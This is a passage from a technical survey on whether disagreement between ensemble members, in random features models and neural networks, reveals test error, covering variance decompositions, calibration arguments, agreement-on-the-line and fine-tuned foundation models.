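Dern, Cunningham and Pleiss (2025), in *Theoretical Limitations of Ensembles in the Age of Overparameterization*, proved a related result for learners trained on the same fixed dataset with squared loss, no penalty and more features than examples. The average of infinitely many such learners gives the same prediction as a single infinitely wide learner on every input. The result does not require very high dimensions or Gaussian features. In a demonstration with six training points, the average of 10,000 learners was not perceptibly different from the infinitely wide learner.

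The theorem explains why the last column of the table stops changing at p = n. An infinite ensemble of learners with p/n = 1.1 already makes the same predictions as an infinitely wide learner, although its members barely resemble one another. The shared part of each learner's output is the infinitely wide learner's prediction, and the private part is the learner's deviation from that prediction.

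The result of Dern and colleagues holds only approximately when there is a small ridge penalty, and it requires that the features not take extreme values too often. ReLU, a common activation function that replaces negative numbers with zero, meets the conditions only in a slightly smoothed form. The equivalence also fails below the threshold. As d'Ascoli and colleagues note, an infinite ensemble of small learners behaves like an infinitely wide learner with a larger ridge penalty, which raises the ensemble's error. At p/n = 0.5, the ensemble's error is 0.096, compared with 0.011 for an infinitely wide learner with the original penalty.

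Past the threshold, making a learner wider has almost the same effect as averaging several learners. Averaging two learners with p features each leaves a private variance of C/(2p/n − 2), while one learner with 2p features has C/(2p/n − 1), where C = 1 − m + σ². In the example without label noise, these are 0.040 and 0.027 at p/n = 2, and both are about 0.004 at p/n = 10. Neither averaging nor widening changes the error of the shared part.

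### Error and disagreement compared

An invented example shows the effect on classification when the shared part stays fixed and only the private part shrinks. The output of an infinite ensemble has a correlation of 0.9 with the target's output, so the ensemble's error is arccos(0.9)/π, or 14.4%. If two members have correlation c with each other, each member's output has correlation 0.9·√c with the target's, so each member's error is arccos(0.9·√c)/π. The two members disagree at a rate of arccos(c)/π. The following values are calculated from these formulas.

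| Correlation between learners | Error of one learner | Disagreement rate | Error of an infinite ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 20.2% | 20.5% | 14.4% |
| 0.95 | 15.9% | 10.1% | 14.4% |
| 0.99 | 14.7% | 4.5% | 14.4% |
| 1 | 14.4% | 0% | 14.4% |

In the first row, the disagreement rate almost exactly matches the error. In the third row, the disagreement rate is only 4.5%, but the learner is wrong on 14.7% of inputs. From the first row to the third, the disagreement rate falls by 78% and the error by 27%.

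The error and the disagreement rate are equal only if c = 0.9·√c, which gives c = 0.81 and a rate of 19.9% for both. In general, if the infinite ensemble has correlation a with the target, the two rates are equal at c = a². Disagreement overstates a single learner's error below that value and understates it above. With a = 0.99, the rates would be equal at c = 0.98, so disagreement would overstate the error until the learners were nearly identical. The match in the first row is therefore a coincidence of size and task, and a user without labels cannot know a.

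Disagreement also approaches its limit more slowly than error does. For squared loss with many features per example, the formula for q0 − q1 implies that 1 − c shrinks in proportion to n/p. If the sign of such a learner's output is its predicted class, the disagreement rate depends on the square root of 1 − c, so it shrinks in proportion to √(n/p). In the noise-free example, it is 4.6% at p/n = 10 and 1.4% at p/n = 100. The part of a learner's error that averaging would remove shrinks faster, in proportion to n/p. When disagreement falls further in large models, error therefore barely improves. From the third row of the classification table to the last, disagreement falls by 4.5 percentage points and error by only 0.3.

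### Separating the sources of variance

The error that remains in the infinite-width limit has several causes. To separate them, d'Ascoli and colleagues averaged a learner's prediction over one source of randomness at a time, first the label noise, then the random first layer, and then the training inputs. The drop in squared error at each step is the variance due to that source. The error left after all three steps is the *bias*, the error of a prediction averaged over every possible training set and seed.

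In the calculation with as many examples as input dimensions and a very small penalty, the variance from label noise and the variance from the first layer both diverge at p = n and then decrease. The bias and the variance from the training inputs each have a kink at p = n and then stay constant. As p/n grows without limit, the variance from the first layer vanishes, but some of the variance from label noise remains.

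Adlam and Pennington (2020) point out in *Understanding Double Descent Requires a Fine-Grained Bias-Variance Decomposition* that splitting the variance by averaging over one source and then the other gives results that depend on the order. Some of the variance comes from the seed and the training data in combination, since an unlucky first layer may do harm only with certain training sets. Averaging over seeds first attributes this joint part to the seed, while averaging over training sets first attributes it to the data, so either source can look like the cause of the peak at p = n.

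Adlam and Pennington therefore list the joint part separately:

- seed variance: average the prediction over all training sets, then take its variance over seeds
- data variance: average the prediction over all seeds, then take its variance over training sets
- joint variance: the total variance minus the other two

At p = n, only the joint variance diverges, so averaging over either seeds or training sets removes the peak. Adlam and Pennington also split the training data into inputs and label noise. The joint variance diverges even with noise-free labels, and label noise makes it worse.

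Lin and Dobriban show in *What causes the test error?* (2020) that such a decomposition is not unique. They treat it as a form of analysis of variance, a general statistical method for dividing variation among its causes. Adlam and Pennington's version is the only one that treats all sources alike and gives consistent totals for every subset of them, but researchers need not impose those requirements.

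Fortunately, the choice makes no difference to what disagreement can show. Two learners with the same training data share the data variance, whatever name it goes by. In the notation of the covariances, with a target of variance 1,

q1 − m² = data variance

q0 − q1 = seed variance + joint variance

(1 − m)² = bias

These three quantities add up to the squared error of one learner, 1 + q0 − 2m. Only q0 − q1 contributes to the gap between two learners trained on the same data.

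### The errors that learners share

Label noise makes the shared error much larger. Take the earlier example with n/d = 2 and add noise with variance 0.2 to the training labels, a fifth of the variance of the target's output. The formulas of Lee and colleagues then give the following parts, measured against the noise-free target:

| Part of the squared error | p/n = 2 | p/n = 10 | No limit | Visible as disagreement on shared data? |
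|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bias | 0.0065 | 0.0065 | 0.0065 | No |
| Data variance from the training inputs | 0.0047 | 0.0047 | 0.0047 | No |
| Data variance from label noise | 0.1465 | 0.1465 | 0.1465 | No |
| Seed variance | 0.0271 | 0.0045 | 0 | Yes |
| Joint variance | 0.2534 | 0.0267 | 0 | Yes |
| Total | 0.4382 | 0.1889 | 0.1577 | |

Disagreement accounts for 64% of the error at p/n = 2, 17% at p/n = 10, and none in the infinite-width limit. Label noise raises the error of an infinitely wide learner from 0.011 to 0.158, a factor of 14, but any two such learners still agree on every input because they have fitted the same wrong labels in the same way.

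This error comes from label noise, but it is epistemic rather than aleatoric, because the table measures distance to the noise-free target and more examples would bring the learner closer to that target. With ten times as many examples, the contribution of label noise in the limit falls from 0.1465 to about 0.010. Disagreement between seeds does not capture this error, even though it is epistemic.

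### A separate training set for each learner

Lee and colleagues compare three pairs of learners, which differ in their first layers, their training data, or both. With no penalty and infinite width, the average squared gap goes to zero only for the pair with the same training data. They conclude that in this limit the training sample determines the learner, regardless of the random weights.

Disagreement between learners with separate training sets can therefore measure the data variance. In the example with label noise, half the average squared gap between two such learners of infinite width is 0.1512, which is 96% of the error of 0.1577. The remaining 0.0065 is bias, which all learners of the same type share.

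As models grow, averaging over training sets also becomes more useful relative to averaging over seeds. Adlam and Pennington consider an ensemble with several seeds and several independent training sets, and one model for each pairing of the two. For a fixed number of models, the best ratio of training sets to seeds is the data variance divided by the seed variance. With the values in the table, this ratio is about 5.6 at p/n = 2 and 34 at p/n = 10.

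Independent training sets are expensive, though, and a user who has more data would normally want to train on all of it. The alternative is to split the existing examples. If two infinitely wide learners in the noisy example each train on one half, they do disagree (half their average squared gap is 0.319), but each learner's error rises from 0.158 to 0.389. Averaging their predictions lowers the error to 0.229, which is still worse than one learner trained on everything. The disagreement is also measured between learners trained on half the data, so the user would have to work out how much of it applies to a learner trained on the full set.

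## The view that disagreement reveals error

In the random features theory, two learners that share their training data can agree on every input and still be wrong. Experiments on neural networks, however, have often found that two networks disagree on about the same share of inputs as each gets wrong. When this holds, one can estimate a model's error without labelled test data by training it twice and counting the disagreements.

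### Deep ensembles

With *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles* (2017), Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell made ensembles of neural networks a standard way to measure uncertainty. They trained several networks, typically five, on the same data with different initial weights and data orders, and averaged the predicted probabilities. They measured how well those probabilities matched the labels of held-out examples. When they showed letters to networks trained only on handwritten digits, the averaged prediction became less certain as they added networks. *Assessing Generalization via Disagreement* (Jiang, Nagarajan and colleagues, 2021) cites several later works finding that single networks are usually overconfident, while ensembles tend to be well calibrated.

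In *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (2019), Ovadia and colleagues tested how well deep ensembles and several other methods stay calibrated when the data change. They used images, text and other data, and made the test inputs progressively less like the training data, for instance by adding noise or blur to photographs. Accuracy and calibration worsened for every method as the difference grew, but ensembles generally stayed the best calibrated.

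Both studies evaluated averaged probabilities, which combine the disagreement between members with each member's own uncertainty. Their results don't show how much error a given disagreement rate implies.

### Two networks and an unlabelled test set

Suppose two networks each misclassify 10% of a test set. Their disagreement rate can range from 0%, if they make identical mistakes, to 20%, if they never misclassify the same input. Nakkiran and Bansal (2020), in *Distributional Generalization*, trained pairs of models on separate datasets of equal size and found that the disagreement rate was nearly equal to the error. This held for neural networks, kernel methods and decision trees, and for training sets of different sizes. But training the second model requires a second labelled dataset, which a user could instead use to measure the first model's error directly.

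Jiang and colleagues found that, for estimating test error from disagreement, a second random seed is nearly as good as a second training set. They mainly trained ResNet18, an 18-layer image classifier, on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 (a similar collection with 100 classes) and SVHN (photographs of house numbers). They varied the network's width, learning rate, weight penalty, batch size and use of data augmentation (random changes to the training images). They stopped each run when the network classified every training image correctly.

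The next table gives averages over 100 networks for each source of randomness, with 10,000 training images.

| What differs between the two networks | CIFAR-10 error | CIFAR-10 disagreement | CIFAR-100 error | CIFAR-100 disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training data and initial weights | 33.6% | 34.8% | 67.9% | 69.5% |
| Training data only | 34.1% | 35.4% | 68.2% | 69.8% |
| Initial weights only | 33.7% | 30.7% | 68.1% | 59.5% |
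| Order of the data only | 33.5% | 30.2% | 67.9% | 58.8% |

Networks trained on separate data disagree slightly more often than they err. When networks share their training data, their disagreement rate falls below their error rate, by about 3 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 9 on CIFAR-100. Sharing data therefore hides some error, as the random features theory predicts, but most of the error still shows up as disagreement. The CIFAR-10 networks of Summers and Dinneen fit this pattern, disagreeing about as often as they erred.

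Disagreement also tracked the smaller differences in error between training settings. When networks trained on CIFAR-10 differed only in data order, a linear fit on disagreement explained 94% of the variation in error across all settings. Part of that figure comes from the large gap between networks trained with and without augmentation. Within each group, the fit explained 73% or 74%. Fully connected networks trained on all of MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, deviated more from equality between disagreement and error, but the equality held again when Jiang and colleagues cut the training set to 2,000 images.

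The disagreement between one pair of networks gives a usable estimate of error. For pairs that differed only in their initial weights, the estimate from a single pair was off by 11.2% of the actual error on average, and the mean over four pairs was off by 3.4%. With one pair, an error of 10% would be estimated as roughly 9% or 11%.

### How calibration produces the equality

Jiang and colleagues proved that the equality holds whenever the ensemble is calibrated in a particular sense. Let q be the share of networks, across all possible training seeds, that vote "cat" on a photograph. The ensemble is calibrated if, among all photographs with vote share q, a share q show cats. This definition uses only the networks' votes, not the probabilities behind them.

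Take the photographs on which 80% of the networks vote "cat" and 20% vote "dog". Two randomly chosen networks disagree if one votes "cat" and the other "dog", in either order:

disagreement = 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 32%

Calibration means that 80% of these photographs show cats, and on those the "dog" voters are wrong, which is 20% of the networks. The other 20% of the photographs show dogs, and on those the "cat" voters are wrong, which is 80% of the networks:

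error of one network = 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 32%

For any other vote share q, the error rate and the disagreement rate are both 2q(1 − q). Every photograph has some vote share, so the two rates match over the whole test set. They match because, among photographs with the same vote share, the true labels follow the same distribution as the vote of a random network. Comparing a network with the label therefore gives the same result, on average, as comparing it with another network.

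The 32% is the error rate of one network chosen at random. The majority vote is "cat" for all these photographs and is wrong on 20% of them, so the disagreement rate overstates the majority vote's error rate.

With more than two classes, the proof counts pairings of a photograph with a class. Let N(q) be the average number of classes per photograph that receive vote share q. Jiang and colleagues call the ensemble calibrated "in aggregate" if a share q of those pairings are correct, meaning that the class is the true one. If the true class has vote share q, a random network is wrong with probability 1 − q. If any class has vote share q, the probability that one network votes for it and another does not is q(1 − q). Adding up over all vote shares gives

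error = sum of q · N(q) · (1 − q)

disagreement = sum of N(q) · q · (1 − q)

The two sums are identical. If calibration is imperfect, error and disagreement differ by at most the total calibration error, which is the sum over all q of the absolute difference between the number of correct pairings and q · N(q). This bound is loose. For CIFAR-10 networks that differed only in initial weights, the calibration error was 0.098, but error and disagreement differed by 0.030.

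The proof does not involve neural networks, the source of the randomness or the origin of the test data. It also does not explain why trained networks should be calibrated. Jiang and colleagues checked by experiment whether they are.

### Matching on average but not on each input

In the group with an 80% vote for "cat", the disagreement rate is 32% on every photograph. But a randomly chosen network is wrong 20% of the time on a photograph that shows a cat and 80% of the time on one that shows a dog. Disagreement overstates the error on the cat photographs, which make up most of the group, and greatly understates it on the dog photographs, but the two deviations cancel in the average. Disagreement can therefore estimate the error rate on a whole dataset, but not the probability of error on one photograph.

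Nakkiran and Bansal found that, in real networks, the disagreement rate exceeds the error rate on many inputs and falls below it on many others. This rules out a simpler explanation they considered for the equality of the two rates, in which every input is either so easy that all networks get it right or so hard that each network guesses at random. The rates would then be equal on each input, at zero on easy inputs and, with ten classes, 90% on hard ones.

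Some simple bookkeeping gives another way to see what the equality requires. Two networks agree if they are both right or if they make the same mistake. A given network is right if both are right or if it alone is right. Subtracting one from the other gives, for any two networks,

error of network 1 − disagreement = probability of the same mistake − probability that only network 1 is right

The equality therefore holds exactly when the two networks make the same mistake as often as network 1 is right and network 2 is wrong. In the group of photographs above, each happens 16% of the time. As learners become more alike, it becomes rarer for only one of them to be right, but their shared mistakes remain, so disagreement falls below error. Accordingly, the Gaussian formulas for random features models satisfy the equality at only one correlation. This does not explain why large trained networks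 stay close to equality.

Calibration also restricts shared mistakes. If every network in a calibrated ensemble votes "cat" on some group of photographs, every one of those photographs must show a cat. By assuming calibration, the proof excludes the errors that disagreement would miss, such as all the networks confidently labelling a dog as a cat.

The converse of the theorem is false. Jiang and colleagues give an example with two classes, in which 10% of networks vote for one class on half of the inputs and 20% vote for it on the other half, so the disagreement rate is 25%. If that class is correct for 25% of the inputs in the first half and none in the second, the error is also 25%, although the ensemble is badly calibrated. Matching rates on one dataset therefore do not prove that the ensemble is calibrated, and the match may disappear if the mix of inputs changes.

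### The objection that calibration needs labels

Kirsch and Gal (2022), in *A Note on "Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement"*, object that the argument is circular. Disagreement gives the error if the ensemble is calibrated on the data in question, but checking calibration requires labels for those data, and anyone who has the labels can count the errors directly. After reading a preprint of this criticism, Jiang and colleagues added it to their paper as a caveat.

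One could avoid the circle by assuming that calibration stays the same from one dataset to another. To test this, Kirsch and Gal trained 25 wide residual networks on CIFAR-10 and evaluated them on the CIFAR-10 test set and on CINIC-10, which adds shrunken ImageNet photographs of the same ten classes. They measured calibration on the images whose disagreement fell below a threshold, then raised the threshold step by step. Calibration worsened on both test sets as the threshold rose, and it was worse overall on CINIC-10. Ensembles with several other architectures showed the same pattern on ImageNet and on a dataset of photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches. The guarantee is therefore weakest on images with high disagreement, where a user most needs to know the error.

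Kirsch and Gal also argue that the theorem explains less than it seems to. The accuracy of a random network is the mean vote share of the true class, and the agreement rate is the mean vote share of the class that a random network predicts. Aggregate calibration means that these two vote shares have the same distribution, so their means must be equal. The condition is much stronger than the conclusion, so the theorem mostly replaces the question of why agreement equals accuracy with the question of why aggregate calibration holds.

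Their reformulation also shows that the theorem does not need an ensemble. A single network with calibrated probabilities satisfies the equality if one draws two random predictions from its output. The disagreement rate in the theorem measures total uncertainty. Error on a noisy dataset includes aleatoric uncertainty, so disagreement can equal the error only if the networks also disagree because of the noise. The standard decomposition would nonetheless count all disagreement between votes as epistemic, because a vote has no uncertainty of its own.

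The equality can fail badly on PACS, a dataset of photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches. Jiang and colleagues fine-tuned ImageNet-pretrained ResNet50 networks on one of the four styles and tested them on the others. The two networks in each pair started from the same ImageNet weights and were fine-tuned on the same images.

| Trained on | Tested on | Error | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
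| Art | Photographs | 5.1% | 5.9% |
| Cartoons | Photographs | 13.6% | 13.3% |
| Cartoons | Art | 25.6% | 25.3% |
| Sketches | Photographs | 52.0% | 29.1% |
| Photographs | Cartoons | 67.2% | 21.0% |
| Photographs | Sketches | 71.8% | 25.0% |

In the first three rows, disagreement is an excellent estimate of the error. The networks in the fifth row are wrong more than twice as often as those in the third, but a user without labels, relying on disagreement, would judge them slightly more accurate. By the bookkeeping identity, two networks trained on photographs make the same mistake on at least 46% of the cartoons (67.2 − 21.0).

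### What survives the objection

The objection weakens the explanation for why disagreement tracks error more than it weakens the evidence that it does. In the same experiment on CIFAR-10 and CINIC-10, Kirsch and Gal found that error increased almost linearly with disagreement, and that the gap between the two stayed roughly constant as disagreement rose, even though calibration deteriorated. They describe this as an intriguing property of deep ensembles that the proposed calibration measures do not explain. The PACS table limits how far one can rely on this property, since the gap there ranges from below 1 point to 47 points depending on the shift, and its size cannot be determined from the unlabelled data.

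Jiang and colleagues suggest that users may be able to assume calibration when new data are of the same kind as the training data. That is plausible for image classifiers like the ones they tested. Labels are also easiest to get for such data, because the user can set aside part of the training set. Using disagreement instead lets the user keep those labels for training, which matters most when labelled data are scarce.

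Even without calibration, disagreement puts a lower bound on error, as the Krogh–Vedelsby identity does for squared loss. When two networks disagree, at least one is wrong, so their average error is at least half their disagreement rate. If they disagree on 60% of a new dataset, their average error on it is at least 30%, whatever the labels are. High disagreement is therefore a reliable sign of high error, but error can also be high when disagreement is low.

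### Agreement-on-the-line

*Agreement-on-the-Line* (Baek, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) shows how to correct the offset without labels from the shifted data. It builds on a finding by Miller and colleagues that if one plots many models' accuracy on familiar data against their accuracy on shifted data, the points often lie almost exactly on a straight line. The line lets one predict a model's accuracy on shifted data from its accuracy on familiar data, but drawing it requires labels for the shifted data.

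Baek and colleagues plotted agreement instead, with one point for each pair of models, and found that the points usually fell on nearly the same line. For most of the shifts, they tested at least 150 networks, including convolutional networks and vision transformers, a more recent type of image model. The two networks in a pair could have different architectures. Both plots use the probit scale, which replaces each percentage with the matching point on the bell curve, so 50% becomes 0 and 90% becomes 1.28.

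For example, when artificial fog was added to CIFAR-10 photographs, the agreement rates gave a line with slope 0.870 and intercept −0.239. A network with 90% accuracy on clear photographs has a probit value of 1.28, so the line predicts a probit value of 0.870 × 1.28 − 0.239 = 0.88 in fog, or about 81% accuracy. The line through the true accuracies, which requires labels for the foggy photographs, has slope 0.834 and intercept −0.228 and gives 80%, only one percentage point lower.

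Baek and colleagues get the best results from a method that also uses how often each network agrees with the others on the shifted data. This method needs at least three networks. The following table compares its estimates with those from simply treating the disagreement rate as the error. R² is the share of the variation that a straight line explains, and the last two columns give the average distance between estimated and true accuracy.

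| Shifted data | R² of accuracy | R² of agreement | Estimate from the line | Raw disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10.1 (new photographs, same classes) | 0.999 | 0.997 | 1.1 points | 6.0 points |
| CIFAR-10 with fog | 0.995 | 0.996 | 1.5 points | 3.5 points |
| fMoW (satellite images) | 0.998 | 0.995 | 1.3 points | 9.0 points |
| iWildCam (wildlife cameras) | 0.738 | 0.424 | 5.0 points | 7.4 points |
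| Camelyon17 (cancer tissue) | 0.263 | 0.226 | 5.5 points | 6.8 points |

The line gives much better estimates than raw disagreement in the first three rows. In the last two, neither accuracy nor agreement follows a line. Baek and colleagues regard this shared failure as a practical advantage, because a user can see from unlabelled data that agreement doesn't follow a line and know not to trust the estimate.

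The networks can also come from a single training run. Comparing versions of one network saved at intervals during the run gave estimates within 2.2 points on CIFAR-10.1 and 3.6 points on ImageNetV2, a new test set for ImageNet. So the method relies on agreement and accuracy falling in the same way when the data change, rather than on the equality of disagreement and error, which concerns separate runs with different seeds.

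That correspondence seems to be specific to neural networks. On foggy CIFAR-10 images, logistic regression, random forests, nearest-neighbour classifiers and random features models all had accuracies on the common line, but their agreement rates were not on it, even where those rates formed a line of their own.

### Why the line can fail

Lee and colleagues analysed disagreement under distribution shift in random features models with squared loss. The training and shifted inputs are both Gaussian but have different covariances. When the models share their training data, have more features than examples and use no ridge penalty, disagreement on the shifted data stays exactly proportional to disagreement on data from the training distribution as the models get wider. The errors on the two distributions also lie on a line with the same slope, but the intercept can differ.

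The split of a learner's error into a shared and a private part explains why. Let D be the private part, which is half the average squared gap between two learners, and let S be the shared part. Past the interpolation threshold, only D changes with the number of features, and it changes by the same factor on familiar and shifted data. If a is the ratio of the two private parts, then

D(shifted) = a · D(familiar)

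error(shifted) = S(shifted) + a · D(familiar) = a · error(familiar) + S(shifted) − a · S(familiar)

The disagreement line has the right slope but lacks the term S(shifted) − a · S(familiar), which consists entirely of errors that the learners share.

A hypothetical shift shows how much this can matter. In the earlier noise-free example, a learner with ten features per training example has an error of 0.020 on familiar data, of which 0.011 is shared. Suppose the shift multiplies the private part by 1.5 and raises the shared part to 0.1. The true error on the shifted data is 0.1 + 1.5 × 0.009, or about 0.114. The disagreement line predicts 1.5 × 0.020 = 0.030, which is too low by a factor of nearly four. With only two features per example, the prediction would be 0.138 and the true error about 0.22, a much smaller relative gap. The line misses a larger share of the error as the learners get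 wider.

Lee and colleagues also identify cases in which the disagreement line itself breaks down:

- With a ridge penalty, the relation is only approximate, and the deviations tend to grow with the penalty.
- With fewer features than examples, there is no line, because the shared part then changes with the number of features too.
- If two learners have the same random first layer and different training data, there is no line at any size.

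The most serious failure occurs when a shift changes how labels depend on inputs, as when a hospital adopts a different definition of a tumour. Disagreement depends only on the inputs and the models' outputs, so the disagreement line stays the same whatever the new labels are. Lee and colleagues trained random features models on three real image datasets, with 1,000 training examples and between 3,000 and 49,000 features. Disagreement followed a line on all three, but the error had no clear linear trend on Camelyon17 or on a corrupted version of a small ImageNet.

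The check that Baek and colleagues recommend works if accuracy follows a line whenever agreement does. It was right to signal a problem with their neural networks on Camelyon17, where agreement and accuracy were both scattered. It was falsely reassuring for the random features models on a version of the same task, where agreement followed a line but accuracy did not. The condition held across the benchmarks that Baek and colleagues examined, but no method that uses only unlabelled data can guarantee it, since one could relabel the new data arbitrarily without changing any agreement rate.

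### Fine-tuned language and image models

Most current applications start from a large pretrained model and fine-tune it, which means training it briefly for a specific task. Copies fine-tuned from the same model may stay so similar that they agree even when they are wrong. *Predicting the Performance of Foundation Models via Agreement-on-the-Line* (2024) tests three ways of making the copies differ: giving each one a different random starting point for its new output layer, a different order of the training data, or a different random tenth of that data.

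The experiments cover CLIP, a model pretrained on images and their captions, and two language models, GPT2-Medium and OPT-125M. The researchers trained only a new output layer on top of CLIP, and fine-tuned all the weights of the language models for at most 20 passes through the data. They then used Baek and colleagues' method to estimate performance on shifted data. The table shows the average error of these estimates as a percentage of the true value.

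| What differs between copies | CIFAR-10 with corruptions | Questions about Amazon reviews | Questions about Reddit posts | Text classification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point of the output layer | 14.6% | 6.3% | 3.5% | 11.7% |
| Order of the data | 37.0% | 10.3% | 9.6% | 15.4% |
| Subset of the data | 35.9% | 16.2% | 13.9% | 15.5% |

Starting the output layer from different weights was the only method that reliably brought the agreement line close to the accuracy line. With the other two methods, the copies agreed almost as often on shifted data as on familiar data even though their accuracy had dropped, so their agreement overstated their robustness.

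This differs markedly from networks trained from scratch, where the source of randomness made little difference. Fine-tuning a model several times with shuffled data is a natural way to build an ensemble, but it gives a much less reliable estimate. Even using different training examples did not help, although in networks trained from scratch this produces more disagreement than a new seed does.

Disagreement between fine-tuned copies of different pretrained models can also indicate error. *Predicting the Performance of Foundation Models via Agreement-on-the-Line* reports that language models pretrained on different text collections and fine-tuned for the same task had matching accuracy and agreement lines, both for answering questions and for classifying text. GPT2-Medium and OPT-125M, used in the tests, have at most a few hundred million parameters, far fewer than the leading language models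 of 2026, and the tasks had short, directly comparable answers. It is therefore unclear how well the method works for much larger models or for long, open-ended answers, which can differ in wording but agree in substance.

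## The view that disagreement measures the training procedure

Disagreement between models can correlate with their errors without measuring how much the training data leave uncertain about a new input. That uncertainty depends only on the data and prior knowledge, while disagreement also depends on the models' size and random initialisation. Some researchers argue that these choices largely determine the disagreement between overparameterised models. If so, disagreement is a poor guide to what the models could still learn from more data.

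### Ensembles and larger single networks

Abe, Buchanan and colleagues (2022), in *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?*, asked what an ensemble of networks offers that a single larger network of similar accuracy does not. A common answer is that the members of an ensemble disagree more on unfamiliar inputs, where their shared training data constrain them less. To test this, they compared the ensemble variance on ordinary test images with the variance on shifted ones, such as blurred photographs or new photographs of the same classes. They used ten ensembles trained on CIFAR-10 and three trained on ImageNet, each with five networks that differed only in their initial weights and data order.

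The variance was higher on the shifted images, but so was each network's own uncertainty. These two quantities add up to the uncertainty of the averaged prediction, as in the variance split for photograph A.

Abe and colleagues found almost no difference in variance between shifted and unshifted images on which the ensemble members were equally uncertain. In every comparison the gap was only a few percentage points, statistically insignificant, or both. If unfamiliarity itself made members disagree, the shifted images should have had higher variance. Shifted images produce more disagreement overall because more of them leave each network unsure. In a separate example, Abe and colleagues show that with exact Bayesian inference, variance does rise on unfamiliar inputs at a fixed level of noise. All their shifted datasets kept the classes of the training data, so the ensemble result does not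 settle what happens with inputs of an entirely new kind.

The ensemble variance on an image measures how much averaging improves the Brier score, which is the squared distance between the predicted probabilities and the correct answer (1 for the true class and 0 for the others). By the Krogh–Vedelsby identity, the variance equals the average member's Brier score minus the ensemble's. Abe and colleagues compared this improvement with the one from using a larger network. An ensemble of four ResNet18 networks and a single network four times as wide had nearly the same Brier score, both on CIFAR-10 (0.084) and on the new photographs of CIFAR-10.1 (0.210). The ensemble and the wider network also improved on a single ResNet18 for much the same images. The correlation between the two improvements was 0.81 on CIFAR-10 and 0.76 on CIFAR-10.1, about as high as between two ensembles of equal performance.

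Abe and colleagues conclude that ensemble variance estimates how much a larger model would improve on an input. The correlation between the improvements from ensembling and from widening the network is weaker evidence for this than it looks, because both are measured against the same ResNet18. On an image that this network gets badly wrong, almost any other good model does better, including an ensemble or a wide network. The variance is the ensemble's improvement over its average member, which can differ a lot from its improvement over one particular member. The experiment does show that ensembling and widening correct mostly the same mistakes.

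Ensembles also had no special advantage on shifted data over single networks that were equally accurate on familiar data. Abe and colleagues plotted accuracy on familiar images against accuracy on shifted ones for 137 CIFAR-10 networks and 78 ImageNet networks, and for ensembles of these networks. The ensembles fell on the same line as the single networks, and the coefficients of the two fitted lines differed by at most 1%. Ensembles that mixed different architectures did no better. Ensembles were still more accurate on shifted data than their own members.

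Abe and colleagues suspected that overparameterisation explains many of these results, but left experiments with weaker learners to later work. They did not claim that the results carry over to random forests or other ensembles of simple models.

### Variance as the distance to an infinitely wide learner

The theorem by Dern and colleagues, described earlier, equates the average of infinitely many learners that have more features than training examples (p > n) with one infinitely wide learner. Its derivation also gives a mathematical reason why disagreement, measured as the variance between learners, should reflect model size.

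A random feature's value on a new input is the sum of a linear function of its values on the n training inputs and a remainder uncorrelated with those values. Because every learner fits the training labels exactly, the linear parts always add up to the same number, the infinitely wide learner's prediction. The remainders add up to the learner's private part, its deviation from that prediction.

If the deviations average to zero over the random features, the average prediction of the ensemble is the infinitely wide learner's prediction. The variance is the average squared distance from that average, so

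ensemble variance = average of (learner's prediction − infinitely wide learner's prediction)²

The ensemble variance is the expected squared difference between a learner's prediction and that of an infinitely wide learner trained on the same data. It does not measure how far the infinitely wide learner's prediction is from the truth.

Averaging small learners, with fewer features than examples, acts like adding a ridge penalty. Dern and colleagues prove, under a mild condition, that this holds for every prediction if the kernel is also modified. The ensemble's average therefore differs from the prediction of the unpenalised, infinitely wide learner. The expected squared change in a member's prediction when it is widened to infinity equals the variance across members plus the square of that difference, so the variance alone understates the change.

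The derivation for large learners requires the deviations to average to zero. They do for Gaussian features, because the remainders are independent of the features' values on the training inputs. Dern and colleagues state the result for a much wider class of features, but zero correlation between the remainders and those values is not enough to make the deviations average to zero. Their proof bounds a weighted sum of positive and negative terms by the unweighted sum, but this bound can fail because the terms in the unweighted sum can cancel.

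A small example shows the problem. Suppose there is one training example, with label 1. Each random feature is equally likely to be 1 on both the training input and the new input, or 2 on the training input and 0 on the new input. An infinitely wide learner predicts 0.2 for the new input. A learner with two features predicts 1, 0.2 or 0, with probabilities of 25%, 50% and 25%, so the average over infinitely many of them is 0.35.

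The discrepancy shrinks quickly as width increases. With 200 features, the average is about 0.201, and the ensemble variance differs from the expected squared change by only about 0.2%. So the theorem is best read as a good approximation for wide learners, which fits the close match that Dern and colleagues saw in simulations.

The theory only partly describes neural networks. Dern and colleagues trained three-layer networks on 12,000 examples from a dataset of Californian house prices. As the networks in a large ensemble became wide enough to fit the training data, at about 80 units per layer, the ensemble's predictions moved closer to those of a single large network. But the errors of two large ensembles were much more similar to each other than to those of a single large network, which the theory does not predict. Dern and colleagues suspect that large single networks are less stable to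 train, but did not investigate this.

### When variance matches a Bayesian measure

Under one assumption, the same theory supports reading disagreement as ignorance. A *Gaussian process* treats the unknown function as random. Before any data arrive, its values at any set of inputs are jointly Gaussian, with covariances that a kernel specifies. Conditioning on the training labels gives a *posterior* distribution, the range of values that remain plausible. Its variance at a new input is a standard measure of what the data leave open there:

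posterior variance = k(x, x) − kₙᵀ K⁻¹ kₙ

Here k(x, x) is the variance at the new input x before any data are observed, kₙ lists the covariances between x and the n training inputs, and K contains the covariances among the training inputs. If there is one training input, both variances are 1, and the correlation between that input and x is 0.8, the posterior variance is 1 − 0.8² = 0.36.

If the features are Gaussian, Dern and colleagues show that

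ensemble variance = posterior variance × ‖h‖² / (p − n − 1)

The divisor is D − N − 1. The function h is the infinitely wide learner, and its squared norm, ‖h‖² = yᵀK⁻¹y, measures how much the function must vary to fit the labels y. Only the posterior variance depends on the new input, so the ensemble ranks inputs by uncertainty in exactly the same order as the Gaussian process, and its learners disagree most where the data constrain the prediction least.

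The size of the variance is another matter. Take 100 training examples, and suppose the labels come from the same Gaussian process, in which case ‖h‖² averages 100. The formula then gives:

| Features p | p − n − 1 | Ensemble variance relative to posterior variance |
|---|---|---|
| 111 | 10 | 10 times as large |
| 201 | 100 | equal |
| 1,101 | 1,000 | one tenth as large |

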